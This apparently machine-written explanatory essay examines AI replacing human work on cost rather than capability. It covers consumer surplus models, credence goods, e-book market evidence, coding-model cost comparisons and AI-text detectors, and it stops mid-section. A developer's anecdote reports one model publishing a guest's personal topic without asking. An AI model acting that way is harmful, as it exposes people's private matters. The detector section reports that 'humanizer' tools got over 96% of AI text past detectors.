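# When AI Replaces People Because It Is Cheaper: What Happens to Quality

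## What does it mean for AI to win on cost rather than capability?

In cost-driven substitution, artificial intelligence (AI) replaces human work because it is cheaper, although its output is worse on at least one thing that buyers value. In capability-driven substitution, AI replaces human work and does the job as well or better. Both are under way in writing, illustration, translation, customer service and programming, and they can look identical from outside the firm, because in both cases the wage bill shrinks and software does something that a person used to do. Only cost-driven substitution takes something away from the buyer, and whether a lower price or a wider choice makes up for the loss varies by market.

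Suppose a phone company charges a customer twice for the same month, and the customer writes in. Having an employee refund the charge might cost the company a few dollars, and having a chatbot do it a few cents. If the chatbot refunds the duplicate as reliably as the employee did, the company has substituted on capability and the saving is a bonus. Now suppose the extra charge comes from a contract the customer took over from a dead parent, with a discount a salesman had promised by phone. The employee would have made some calls, but the chatbot replies that the charges match the plan and closes the case. If the company uses the chatbot anyway, because the saving on thousands of easy complaints outweighs the trouble from a few hundred hard ones, it has substituted on cost.

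A rough test is to ask whether the company would go back to people if people and software cost the same. One company can give different answers for duplicate charges and for disputed contracts, so the labels fit tasks better than whole jobs. (The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo have a related term, so-so automation, for automation that displaces workers while raising productivity very little.)

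"Worse" is also ambiguous, because a system can be better on one dimension of quality and worse on another. Accuracy differs from the ability to resolve hard cases, since a system can be very accurate on common questions and still fail nearly all the rare ones. Originality matters a great deal in a novel but hardly at all in a phone bill. Accountability requires an identifiable person who is responsible for a mistake and has the authority to correct it. The chatbot may be faster than the employee and available at three in the morning, but worse at handling a contract dispute. Customers with simple problems would then prefer the chatbot and customers with complicated ones the employee, so someone has to decide how much each dimension counts before ranking them overall.

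### Three claims that people run together

Complaints about cheap AI usually mix three claims: that average quality fell, that the best quality became unavailable, and that consumers are worse off. Each can be true while the others are false. If a phone company replaces its telephone line with a chatbot that answers most people faster, average service may well improve, but a customer with an unusual problem, such as an inherited contract, can no longer reach anyone who could help.

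The third claim needs its own measure, consumer surplus, which economists define as what a product is worth to its buyers minus what they pay for it. A reader who values a novel at $10 and buys it for $7 has a surplus of $3. If a weaker, partly machine-written novel is worth only $6 to that reader but sells for $2, the surplus is $4, and the reader is better off despite the drop in quality. At a price of $5, the surplus would be $1 and the reader would be worse off.

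Evidence from e-books supports the first of the three claims but not the other two. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026) summarises research by the economists Imke Reimers and Joel Waldfogel on Amazon e-books before and after ChatGPT. Average quality fell, but the top 100 new titles in each category and month showed no statistically significant change. Titles ranked below the top 100 got better at any given rank, because so many more books were released that there were more decent ones, even though the typical book was worse. Releases rose from 3.6 million in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25, and Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that consumer surplus rose by about 5%. They estimate that it would have fallen by 13% if average quality had dropped without an increase in releases. These surplus figures come from a model that compares hypothetical worlds and depends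 on how well they measured quality.

Whether buyers can protect themselves depends on when they can judge what they are getting. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) illustrates the usual classification, which Phillip Nelson began in 1970 and Michael Darby and Edi Karni extended in 1973. Buyers can inspect search goods, such as clothes, before paying. They learn the quality of experience goods, such as wine, only by using them. With credence goods, such as car repairs and medical treatment, they remain unsure even afterwards. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) points out that a driver can see that the car runs again but can't tell whether a cheaper repair would have been enough.

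AI output falls into all of these classes. A stock image is close to a search good because the buyer sees it before paying, an e-book is an experience good, and a translation into a language the buyer can't read is a credence good. The billing reply could be an experience good or a credence good. A customer who knows about the double charge will notice if the next bill repeats it, but one who never learns that the discount was still owed can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. Dulleck and Kerschbamer call it undertreatment when someone who needed an elaborate treatment gets a cheap, simple one, and this is the failure to expect when a firm saves money on hard cases. If enough buyers can't tell good from bad, the market can become a lemons market, in which buyers pay an average price and good sellers leave.

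### Why strong models do not settle the matter

Cost-driven substitution can remain a problem even though the best AI systems in late 2026 are very good, because customers deal with whatever system a firm chose to pay for. That system may run on a cheaper model, and it may lack access to billing records or the authority to issue a refund. Even a very capable model can only recite the refund policy if it can't open the customer's account. There may also be nobody at the firm reading its answers.

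*AWS adds open-weight AI model Ergo for agentic coding and complex workloads* (Gillin, 2026) lists cost among the reasons for companies' growing interest in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *AWS Launches Amazon Ergo As Partners See Open-Weight AI Opportunity* (Millward, 2026) reports that IT suppliers are looking at smaller models as a way to control their customers' AI bills.

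Ergo, an AI model that Amazon (2026) released on 1 December, costs less than a leading competitor but completes fewer software tasks. On tasks drawn from Amazon's own businesses and kept out of Ergo's training, it passed 65.4%, while Claude Opus 5.5, a leading model from the AI company Anthropic, passed 85.3%. Ergo cost $1.41 per task on average, which Amazon's cloud division puts at a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), and it finished about 3.5 times as fast. The comparison doesn't include human programmers, but a firm choosing between the two models faces the same kind of decision as one choosing between a chatbot and an employee.

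Which one is cheaper in the end depends on what a failure costs. The Rundown AI advises buyers to compare the cost of an accepted result, including retries and human review, and the published figures allow a rough calculation. If Ergo's $1.41 is a tenth of the price, an attempt by Opus 5.5 costs about $14.10. Suppose that someone checks every attempt at a cost of *c* dollars, and that each retry passes at the same rate as the first try. The cost of one good result is then

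(1.41 + *c*) / 0.654 for Ergo, and (14.10 + *c*) / 0.853 for Opus 5.5.

If checking is free, a correct result costs about $2.20 with Ergo and $16.50 with the better model. The two are equal when the cost of checking an attempt, *c*, is about $40, or 24 minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. Above that, the better model is cheaper. The true break-even point is probably lower, because a model that fails a task once is likely to fail it again. A lower model price doesn't by itself reduce the cost of checking. A firm that skips checking pays only $1.41 per task with Ergo, but about 35 in every hundred results that reach users are faulty, compared with 15 for the better model.

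The gap between the two models also depends on the kind of work. On DeepSWE, a public coding test, Ergo scored 74.2 and Opus 5.5 scored 71.3. On Amazon's very long tasks, Ergo scored 20.5 and Opus 5.5 scored 60.1, and on Amazon's ratings of code quality they scored 32.1 and 49.6. A buyer who looked only at DeepSWE would think the cheaper model was just as good. Ergo also beat Anthropic's previous-generation model, Opus 4.8, which passed 40.8% of the tasks in Amazon's main test, so "worse" here means worse than the current best.

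One software developer's test illustrates what scores leave out, though a single run is only an anecdote. In *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, Bien gave Ergo and Opus 5.5 the same podcast transcript to turn into an episode page. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35 and returned 20 verified links, while Opus 5.5 cost $1.04 and returned 32. Opus 5.5 asked whether to leave out a personal topic that the guest had raised, and Ergo included it without asking. But Ergo opened the pages it linked to and found a notice that one startup's team was joining another company, while Opus 5.5 worked out the same addresses without opening them. Few buyers would have thought to test for either difference.

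### Measuring quality

Researchers can rarely observe quality directly, so they use stand-ins. For books, Reimers and Waldfogel counted the reader ratings each title had received, adjusted for how long it had been on sale, and checked the counts against estimated sales. This measure reflects how many people bought a book and cared enough to rate it. It can't distinguish a good book from a well-advertised one, and it understates the value of a book that matters a lot to a few readers. Sales can also mislead when AI makes products cheaper, because a lower price raises sales even when quality falls.

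Customer service managers often track repeat contacts, the share of customers who come back about the same problem within some number of days. A chatbot that resolves nothing will still look fine on this measure if its customers give up, switch to another company, or, as with credence goods, never find out that the answer was wrong.

Expert error counts measure quality most directly. In *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025) checked by hand 100 articles that software had labelled as AI-generated and 100 that it had labelled as human. They found at least one made-up claim in 41% of the AI-labelled articles and 5% of the human-labelled ones. Such counts are slow and expensive, so samples are small. They also give a misdated event the same weight as a fabricated quotation. The two groups of articles may differ in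 other ways too, since AI use was more common at small local papers with fewer editors.

### Telling who wrote it

Most studies of AI's effect on a market also have to establish which work came from AI. They can't rely much on disclosure. Russell and colleagues examined 200 articles that their software had flagged for AI use, each from a different newspaper, and only seven disclosed any. Researchers therefore use AI text detectors, which estimate whether a language model wrote a text.

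A detector gives each text a score and labels the text AI if the score is above a threshold. According to Epoch AI, GPTZero bases its score on how surprising the word choices are and how much that surprise varies through the text, since language models tend toward predictable wording. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers trained on examples of human and AI writing. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, define the false positive rate as the share of human texts that a detector labels AI, and the false negative rate as the share of AI texts that it labels human. Raising the threshold lowers the false positive rate and tends to raise the false negative rate. Jabarian and Imas propose that users pick the highest false positive rate they can tolerate, say 0.5%, set the threshold to meet it, and then compare how much AI text each detector catches.

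Tools differ widely. In the same study an open-source detector misclassified up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (2025), a University of Chicago research brief, while Pangram's error rates were close to zero. Epoch AI tested the June 2026 versions of three commercial detectors on 495 human passages from before ChatGPT and on AI passages of two kinds, one written from a plain prompt and one imitating a particular author:

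| Error | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human text flagged as AI | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| Plain AI text missed | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI text imitating an author, missed | 10% | 11% | 18% |
| The same, scientific writing only | 25% | 24% | 29% |

General-purpose models have caught up with specialist AI-text detectors. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave leading models one text at a time and a simple instruction. Of 9,687 human documents in English, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon wrongly flagged one as AI-written, and Pangram flagged none. On news published after the models' release, the models flagged between 0.5% and 5% of the articles that Pangram had classified as human, and nobody knows for certain which was right.

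Small differences in the false positive rate matter enormously in a large survey. Russell and colleagues ran Pangram over some 186,000 newspaper articles, and it flagged about 17,000 as wholly or partly AI-written. To check for false alarms they ran it on 5,029 opinion pieces from before December 2022, when almost nobody had such tools, and it flagged five, or 0.1%. At that rate fewer than 200 of the 17,000 flags would be mistakes. At 4%, nearly 7,000 would be. (Some members of the team, and one of Desai's co-authors, work for Pangram's maker. Jabarian and Imas declare no such tie.)

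Detectors are much weaker on text that mixes human and AI writing, which is how many people use AI. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had a language model polish published abstracts written by humans. Pangram and GPTZero had flagged none of the 2013–15 originals, but they flagged between 38% and 80% of the polished versions, depending on the detector and the period. When the researchers ran AI-written text through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to escape detection, more than 96% of it got past both detectors. A year earlier, Jabarian and Imas had found that Pangram held up against a different humanizer, so such results go out of date quickly. On admissions essays from before ChatGPT, GPTZero's false positive rate rose about tenfold once researchers counted "mixed" verdicts and accepted low-confidence ones, according to *AI-written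 admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026).

Even a perfect detector would show only who wrote a text, so a study of quality has to measure quality separately. Karr and colleagues found that detector scores rose with long words and academic vocabulary. A researcher who sorted texts with a detector and then graded the two groups on style would therefore partly be grading the same features the detector used to sort them. Checking facts, as Russell and colleagues did, largely avoids this problem.

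## Can consumers be better off with a worse but cheaper product?

Yes, if the price falls far enough, as with the novel that went from $7 to $2. How far is enough depends on who is buying, so economists approach the question with models of vertical differentiation, in which all buyers agree which version of a product is better but differ in how much they will pay for it. Mussa and Rosen (1978), in *Monopoly and Product Quality*, set out a version that much later work has borrowed. Each buyer wants at most one unit. A buyer with taste θ (theta) for quality gets a surplus of

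θ*q* − *p*

from a product of quality *q* at price *p*. The buyer picks whichever version gives the largest surplus, or buys nothing if every version would give less than zero. When firms compete freely, each version sells for what it costs to make.

A high θ can mean that someone cares a lot about quality or just has money. In the other classic model, from *Relaxing Price Competition Through Product Differentiation* (Shaked and Sutton, 1982), buyers have identical tastes and differ only in income. So a poor tenant who badly needs a good translation of an eviction notice may still have a low θ, and the sums below would count that tenant's loss as small.

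### A worked example

Suppose buyers' tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Human work has quality 1 and costs 0.5 to make. AI work has quality 0.4 and costs 0.05.

Before AI arrives, human work sells at cost. Everyone with θ above 0.5 buys it, and the other half of the population buys nothing. Each buyer's surplus rises linearly from 0 at θ = 0.5 to 0.5 at θ = 1, so total surplus is the area of a triangle, ½ × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125.

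When AI work goes on sale at 0.05, each buyer compares a surplus of 0.4θ − 0.05 from AI work with θ − 0.5 from human work. Buyers with θ above 0.75, where the two are equal, stay with human work. Those between 0.125 and 0.75 buy the AI version, and those below 0.125 still buy nothing. The average quality of what people buy drops from 1 to 0.57, but total surplus rises by more than a third, to 0.172, and nobody is worse off.

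If human work then disappears, total consumer surplus falls to 0.153. Compared with before AI, that is still higher, but buyers with θ above 0.75 are worse off, and the surplus of the buyer with the highest θ falls from 0.5 to 0.35.

The last case has a single AI seller and no human work. If tastes are spread evenly, a monopolist's best price is halfway between the product's quality and its unit cost. Jing and Radner (2004) derive this rule for a range of qualities in *Nonconvex Production Technology and Price Discrimination*. Here the price is (0.4 + 0.05)/2 = 0.225.

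| On sale | Price | Who buys | Consumer surplus | Worse off than with human work alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human work, at cost | 0.50 | θ above 0.5 | 0.125 | – |
| Both, at cost | 0.50 and 0.05 | Human work above 0.75, AI from 0.125 to 0.75 | 0.172 | Nobody |
| AI only, at cost | 0.05 | θ above 0.125 | 0.153 | θ above 0.75 |
| AI only, monopoly | 0.225 | θ above 0.5625 | 0.038 | Everyone who used to buy |

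In the monopoly case, no consumer gains, because the people who found human work too expensive don't think the AI version is worth paying 0.225 for either.

The last row makes AI look a little worse than it should, because it combines worse work with the loss of competition. If a monopolist had already been selling the human work, the price would have been 0.75 and consumer surplus only 0.031. Moving from that monopoly to an AI monopoly would leave buyers slightly better off as a group, and only those with θ above 0.875 would lose.

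The example also assumes buyers can tell which version they are getting. Someone who pays 0.5 for what turns out to be AI work gets 0.4θ − 0.5, which is a loss even for the buyer with the highest θ. The example leaves out variety, which accounted for the estimated gain to e-book readers.

### How much of the saving has to reach buyers?

Pass-through is the share of a cost saving that reaches buyers as a lower price. In the example, replacing human work with AI saves 0.45 per unit. The AI monopolist cuts the price from 0.5 to 0.225, passing on 61% of the saving, but consumer surplus still falls by more than two thirds.

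The required pass-through is so high because the lower price must also make up for the lower quality. When only one version is on sale, total consumer surplus is (*q* − *p*)²/2*q*. Setting this equal to the old market's surplus of 0.125 gives a break-even price of about 0.084 for the AI version, or pass-through of 92%. At any higher price, buyers as a group are worse off than they were in the old market.

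The bar for buyers to come out ahead is much lower if human work stays on sale at 0.5. An AI seller with no AI rivals would earn the most by charging 0.125, because nobody would choose the AI version at 0.2 or more. Human work therefore holds the price down even for people who buy the AI version. Consumer surplus would be 0.137, so buyers would be better off even though this seller passes on much less of its savings than a competitive market would.

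Sellers of human work may also have market power. In Shaked and Sutton's model, firms decide whether to enter, then choose a quality, then set a price. Exactly two enter, and they choose different qualities because two firms with similar products would undercut each other until neither made a profit. A third firm would set off the same kind of price war, so it stays out. This result depends on special assumptions that production costs nothing and that the richest buyer has between two and four times the income of the poorest, so it doesn't justify predicting two-firm AI markets. But firms more generally have an incentive to differ from their rivals in quality, which gives an AI seller a reason to keep its product basic. In the worked example with one human seller and one AI seller, the human seller charges 0.625 and the AI seller charges 0.15. Consumer surplus is 0.091, about three times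 its level under a human monopoly but well below the 0.125 under competing human sellers.

It is unclear whether real savings reach buyers, and two studies from April 2026 point in opposite directions. *Early Evidence on the Relationship Between AI, Costs, and Prices* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) uses the US national accounts to compare the quarter of private industries that reported using AI most with the rest. In 2022 and 2023, prices in the heavy-use industries grew about 2% a year more slowly than in the others, and labour's share of costs fell. This is what would happen if competition passed savings on to buyers, though Highfill and Samuels don't claim that AI was the cause. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Inflation* (Abo-Zaid, 2026) sorts industries by how much of their work consists of analysis and information processing. Producer prices in the more exposed industries rose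 faster after late 2022, by 0.75 to 1 percentage point a year. Expensive computing power and energy might explain this, as might AI pricing tools that help firms charge more.

The two studies may disagree partly because they classify industries differently. An industry full of analytical work is exposed to AI whether or not its firms have adopted it. Neither study tests whether the quality of what these industries sold changed, so even the more favorable result can't show that buyers gained.

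Some of the saving may also go to the AI supplier. *Artificial Intelligence, Competition, and Welfare* (Athey and Scott Morton, 2025) models a supplier with market power that charges firms for access and for each use. Usage fees raise the firms' costs, and access fees reduce variety by keeping some firms out. If one fee is capped, the supplier makes its profit through the other. In the worked example, a usage fee that raised the cost of AI work from 0.05 to 0.084 would eliminate the gain from an AI-only market, no matter how strongly the firms using AI competed.

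*Will AI Intensify or Weaken Market Competition?* (San Francisco Fed, 2026) presents a model in which large firms that adopt AI early gain market share at first, then lose some of it to smaller adopters. If the model is right, firms probably pass the smallest share of their cost savings on to consumers in the early years.

### How human work can vanish while people still want it

In the example, a quarter of the population still prefers human work after AI arrives. Whether they can still buy it depends on fixed costs, which sellers have to pay however few customers they have. An illustrator has to maintain skills and equipment, and a translation agency has to keep specialists on call.

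Suppose human work has a fixed cost, measured per head of the population, on top of the 0.5 per unit. Before AI, human sellers could earn at most 0.0625 per head towards it, by charging 0.75 and selling to a quarter of the population. Once the AI version sells for 0.05, their best price is 0.575, an eighth of the population buys, and they earn 0.0094 per head. If the fixed cost is between 0.0094 and 0.0625, human sellers could cover it before AI but can't now.

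That exit is sometimes a waste. Selling human work at cost alongside AI adds 0.019 to consumer surplus (0.172 minus 0.153). If the fixed cost of human work is 0.015, its remaining customers gain more than that from having it, but no single price can raise enough money to cover the fixed cost. If the fixed cost is 0.03, keeping human work available would cost more than its customers gain, though they still lose something when it goes. Subscriptions or patronage, which collect more from the keenest buyers, could save the human option in some cases where a single price fails.

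Several recent models use the same mechanism. In *AI as a Centripetal Technology*, Turegeldinova, Amralinova and colleagues (2025) find that as AI gets more capable, prices fall but fewer firms can cover their fixed costs, so buyers have fewer sellers to choose from.

Krasowski (2026), in *Generative AI, Information Supply and Quality Online*, applies it to websites. Creators earn money in proportion to their traffic and publish only if that covers a fixed cost. If a chatbot takes half of all users, the number of sources halves unless AI also halves the cost of producing them. While the chatbot is weak, improving it lowers the average quality of what people read, because a better chatbot draws them away from better sources. Once it is good enough at combining what creators have written, further improvement raises quality, eventually above the level without AI. Krasowski hasn't yet fitted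 the model to data, and the result depends on an assumed distribution of quality in which a few sources are always excellent. The result also concerns the quality of what people consume, not consumer surplus.

*Paying Creators for Training Data Can Increase AI Displacement* (Luo, Manzoor and colleagues, 2026) models a platform that sells the work of two creators alongside AI content trained on it. AI content can match each buyer's taste exactly, while a creator's work suits some buyers better than others. Creators pay a cost to take part, and if they leave, the platform loses their training data. When the platform doesn't pay for the data, it has to price human work so that even the weaker creator sells enough to stay. When it does pay, it can raise the price of human work until the weaker creator sells nothing and stays only to supply data. The AI content has the same quality and price either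 way. Both creators earn more and total surplus rises, but consumers lose, because the platform can charge AI users everything the content is worth to them. The model has only one platform and two creators, so it gives little idea of how often this happens.

### A ceiling on AI quality and a gap above it

*Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) extends vertical differentiation to include harm from the sheer volume of AI output and creators with different levels of skill. In the model, the cost of human work rises with the square of its quality, while AI work costs very little up to a quality ceiling that AI can't exceed. The least skilled creators leave the market, those in the middle switch to AI and produce at the ceiling, and the most skilled continue to work without AI. Nobody makes work just above the ceiling, because it would cost far more than AI work and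 buyers would pay only a little extra for it. Zhang and Zhang call this gap the "middle-class hollow".

The idea predates generative AI. Jing and Radner proved that a monopolist with several production technologies, such as a printer maker with both ink-jet and laser models, will leave gaps in the range of qualities it sells.

A gap need not hurt buyers. Change the worked example so that human workers can supply any quality *q* at a cost of *q*²/2, which keeps the cost of quality 1 at 0.5, and suppose everything sells at cost. A buyer with taste θ chooses quality θ. The buyer at θ = 0.5 pays 0.125 for quality 0.5 and gets a surplus of 0.125. AI work of quality 0.4 at a price of 0.05 gives the same buyer a surplus of 0.15. Everyone with θ between about 0.16 and 0.64 switches, and human work of those qualities loses all its customers. That is terrible for the people who made it, but every buyer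 who switched gains, and the switchers with θ below 0.4 get better work than before.

Congestion is the bigger threat to buyers in Zhang and Zhang's model. A buyer's surplus there is

θ*q* − *p* − β ln(1 + η*D*)

where *D* is the volume of AI output on the market, η sets its scale, and β measures how much the clutter bothers people. The last term stands for the extra time and effort of finding anything. Everyone who buys pays it, including those who only want human work, and no AI seller has a reason to hold back, since each adds only a little to the total. Zhang and Zhang argue that if β is above some threshold, cheaper AI lowers total welfare even though prices fall. In the two-product example with everything at cost, a search cost of about 0.058 per purchase would cancel the entire gain from AI. That is slightly more than the AI work itself costs. Buyers who stay with human work lose at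 any search cost above zero.

The gap and the sorting of creators follow mathematically from the model's assumptions. The congestion result is close to true by construction, because a large enough penalty will outweigh any benefit. Whether it holds in real markets depends on the size of the penalty, β, which Zhang and Zhang didn't estimate. They set it to 2.0 to make welfare rise and then fall as AI spreads.

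Consumers are better off in the paper's baseline simulation, where AI costs 5% as much as human work and its quality is capped at 65% of human quality. Consumer surplus rises from 0.132 to 0.558, and the share of consumers who buy anything rises from 14% to 48%. Some of the gain comes from added competition, however, because the simulation starts from a human monopoly. The paper also reports that the average price fell by 72%, which can't be right. The price of human work falls from 2.32 to 2.00 and AI work is priced at 1.10, so even a buyer who switched to AI pays only 53% less.

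A second simulation follows 50 human creators and three AI systems over 200 periods. Human creators almost disappear, and then about 18% of the original number re-establish themselves in more creative work. Zhang and Zhang searched for settings under which some humans would survive, so the recovery also partly results from their choice of settings.

The assumption of a fixed ceiling on AI quality will probably become outdated soonest. In the original two-product example, if AI quality rose from 0.4 to 0.55 at the same cost, no buyer would prefer human work, even though it would still be nearly twice as good. No buyer would be worse off than before AI.

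## Why would a firm cut quality further than its customers want?

A firm gains from replacing a worker with AI when it saves more than it loses from the drop in quality through refunds, lost customers or a lower price. The change is efficient, meaning that the people affected gain more in total than they lose, only when the saving exceeds the whole loss from lower quality, including the part that falls on others.

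Suppose AI saves a phone company $4 per customer contact but makes each contact worth $10 less to the average customer. If only $3 of that loss reaches the company, it gains $1 and makes the switch. Customers lose the other $7, so the company and its customers together lose $6 per contact. The company couldn't fully compensate customers with a price cut, because it has gained only $1 to give back.

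The company doesn't have to bear the whole $10 loss to make the right choice. In this example, it would keep its employees if it bore more than $4. When an annoyed customer moves to a rival, the company loses all its profit on that customer, and the rival gains much of it. A company whose customers switch easily might therefore make the opposite mistake and keep people on work that AI does well enough.

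A company is likely to bear only a small share of the loss from lower quality if it has market power, works for a fixed price, or serves people who can't leave.

### Customers on the verge of leaving

Suppose the phone company has no close rivals, charges everyone the same price, and hears from each customer once a month. The average customer values talking to a person at $10, but the customers closest to cancelling value it at $3. If the company switches to a chatbot, it has to cut the monthly price by $3 to keep those customers. The others would stay anyway, so it has no reason to cut the price further.

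Michael Spence made the general point in *Monopoly, Quality, and Regulation* (1975): prices don't reveal how much quality is worth to buyers who aren't on the margin. Ellison (2022), in *Monopoly*, a set of lecture slides from MIT, derives it in a few lines. Line buyers up by willingness to pay, and let *v* be what a buyer will pay for a product of quality *q* that costs *c*(*q*) to make. A firm that charges one price can't charge more than the last buyer it serves will pay. So it raises quality until

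the gain in *v* to the last buyer = the rise in unit cost.

The best quality for everyone it serves would satisfy

the average gain in *v* across all its buyers = the rise in unit cost.

If keener buyers also care more about quality, the firm stops too early.

Even so, a monopolist's quality is not always too low overall. In the earlier example, suppose human work of quality *q* costs *q*²/2 and tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 1. A monopolist that can offer only one version chooses quality 2/3 and sells it to the top third of buyers, who as a group would be best served by 5/6. A planner limited to one version would also choose 2/3, because it would serve the top two thirds, whose average taste is lower. The two effects cancel exactly here, and the harm from monopoly is that half as many people get the product as under the planner.

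Ellison uses the iPhone's camera as an example in the accompanying lecture. The average owner may want a better camera than the least keen owner will pay for, but if Apple sold phones to everyone, the average owner would want a cheaper phone. If all buyers were identical, a monopolist would choose the efficient quality.

Spence's argument is therefore strongest for a company that already serves nearly everyone, such as a phone network or a bank. It also assumes that the customers who value human help most are the least likely to leave. If they are the first to leave, the company has reason to keep more human help than the average customer wants.

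A company could also sell human support as an extra for a little over $4 a month, and nearly everyone who valued it at more than that would buy it. This works only if customers know in advance that they will need help and enough of them sign up to cover the fixed cost of keeping staff.

### Fixed prices and vague contracts

Many organisations pay a contractor to deal with the public. Hart, Shleifer and Vishny (1997), in *The Proper Scope of Government*, ask when a government should do this rather than use its own staff, with prisons as their main case. In their model, the contract sets a price and describes a basic service, but part of the quality is non-contractible, meaning that both sides can see it but neither could prove it to a court.

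Whoever runs a public service can look for ways to cut costs, which usually harm quality, and for ways to improve the service. A contractor can cut costs without asking the government and keep all the savings. To be paid for an improvement, it has to negotiate with the government, and it expects to get half the value. It therefore puts too much effort into cutting costs, because it ignores the harm to quality, and too little into improvements.

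Suppose a city pays a firm a fixed price to answer questions about housing benefits. For $1 million the firm can automate the simple questions, which saves it $4 million and does $1 million of damage to residents. For $4 million it can automate nearly everything, which saves $8 million and does $4 million of damage. The firm makes $3 million from the first option and $4 million from the second, so it chooses the second. After subtracting the damage to residents, the first option has a net benefit of $2 million and the second has none.

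Hart and colleagues assume that each extra dollar of damage comes with at least a dollar of savings, which excludes cases such as saving $4 by doing $10 of damage. They note that such cases would be easy to analyse. A fixed-price contractor would bear none of the $10 loss, so it would replace its staff for any saving, however small.

Public employees, by contrast, need the government's approval for any change, so they take the damage to quality into account. But they keep at most half of what a change is worth, so they find too few savings and improvements. In the model, the contractor is always cheaper, and its quality may be higher or lower. Hart and colleagues think that private provision is arguably both cheaper and better in most cases.

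So a fixed price leads to bad service mainly where cutting costs does a lot of damage and there is little room to improve it. A wrong answer about parking hours does little harm compared with one that stops an eligible family from claiming benefits.

The model also assumes that neither side can switch partners once the contract begins. That fits a prison better than a chatbot that the client can cancel at a month's notice. Chats also leave transcripts that a client can sample and write standards for, so a contract can cover more of their quality. But a city that mainly wants a smaller budget may not want to check them.

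### Customers who can't leave

In standard theory, having captive customers isn't by itself a reason to serve them badly, because a monopolist that can raise its price profits from any improvement that its least keen buyers will pay for. The theory therefore explains a monopoly's high prices better than its bad products, though people often blame monopoly for bad products. Ellison mentions Microsoft Windows and a campus cafeteria whose customers complain about both the food and the prices.

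A firm can cut quality further than its customers want when the price can't respond to quality. A phone customer with 18 months left on a contract pays the same whoever answers the phone. Suppose worse service leaves each customer $10 worse off. If three customers in ten are free to leave, and the company has to make up the full loss to those three, it bears an average of $3 per customer. A regulator can have the same effect by capping the price. Hart and colleagues cite Vickers and Yarrow (1988), who discuss a possible decline in quality at British Telecom after it was privatised and its prices were capped. The link between price and quality is also weak when one party pays for a service and another uses it, as with prisoners and people claiming benefits.

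Few people investigate how a phone company handles disputes before they have one. This argument would be weaker if they did. Customers who knew at signing that a chatbot would handle complaints, and how much worse off that would leave them, would pay less for the contract, so the company would bear the loss.

Competition can close the gap entirely under certain conditions. Hart and colleagues consider a market in which buyers pay for the service themselves and can judge its quality, and many sellers compete at every level of quality. A seller that cuts quality there gets a correspondingly lower price, so it bears the whole loss and makes the efficient choice. In the phone example, a rival could offer human service for $4 more and win every customer who thought it was worth the extra money. AI would replace people only where it saved more than the lost quality was worth to buyers, and lower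 prices would leave buyers better off. How often replacing people to save money does harm therefore depends largely on how many markets meet these conditions. Hart and colleagues think that buyers can judge the quality of most goods, and plausibly of education, but probably not of health care.

### So-so automation

Economists in the tradition of Acemoglu and Restrepo distinguish two effects of automation. In the displacement effect, machines take over tasks, and the workers who did them lose their jobs or move to other tasks. In the productivity effect, costs fall, so buyers can afford more and firms hire people for other work. *Automation* (Restrepo, 2023) reviews research on both. These economists call automation "so-so" when the displacement is large and the productivity gain is small. A machine that costs $19 an hour displaces a $20-an-hour worker just as one that costs $2 does, but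 it saves $1 an hour instead of $18.

Acemoglu's standard examples are self-checkout and automated phone menus. In Robohub's *Study finds stronger links between automation and inequality*, Acemoglu notes that shoppers at a self-checkout do work that paid staff used to do. The shop's saving is therefore larger than the overall gain. If a cashier would have taken two minutes at $18 an hour, the shop saves 60 cents. If the shopper spends three extra minutes and values them at $15 an hour, the shopper loses 75 cents, and the change is wasteful even if the machine is free. A shopper who avoids a long queue may be better off.

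Sara Brown, writing for MIT's business school, adds that so-so technologies do little for quality of service either. These technologies overlap with cost-driven substitution but aren't the same thing. The $19 machine could do the job exactly as well as the worker, which would make it so-so but not cost-driven. AI work that costs a tenth as much as human work and is somewhat worse is cost-driven, but it may raise productivity too much to count as so-so.

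Acemoglu argues that firms were already automating too much before the current wave of AI. According to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, call-centre automation isn't always more productive than people, but it costs firms less. One reason a firm might automate too much is that it may pay workers more than they could earn elsewhere. Suppose a call-centre employee earns $20 an hour and could earn $15 in another job, and a system that does the work equally well costs $18 an hour. The firm saves $2 an hour, but the economy spends $18 to free up time worth $15. If the $4 saving in the phone example includes some of this wage premium, the true loss per contact is more than $6.

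The best-known evidence is about wages. MIT News reports Acemoglu and Restrepo's finding that automation explains 50% to 70% of the change in wage inequality between groups of US workers from 1980 to about 2016. This finding doesn't show whether customers got worse service. The self-checkout and phone-menu examples are about service, but they are illustrations, and Acemoglu's remark that nobody likes phone menus isn't a measurement.

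Buyers may also have gained from lower prices, through the productivity effect that Restrepo describes. According to Bloomberg Law's *How ‘Meh’ AI Could Cost Companies More Than It Saves* (2025), Acemoglu fears a future full of so-so automation, but very cheap AI doesn't fit that description well. If AI handles a contact for a few cents instead of a few dollars, the saving is large, and whether the change is worthwhile depends on how much quality is lost. (A separate argument, from Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, is that firms automate too much because laid-off workers spend less at other firms. Their model holds quality fixed.)

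### When careful work gets harder to buy

In the phone example, quality falls too far because the company bears only part of the loss. Fahn, Li and Sun (2026) show in *Toward a Bad Job Economy* that quality can fall too far even when the firm bears the whole loss. In their model, people keep their jobs and use AI to do them, and the firm has to find a way to pay for care that it can't observe.

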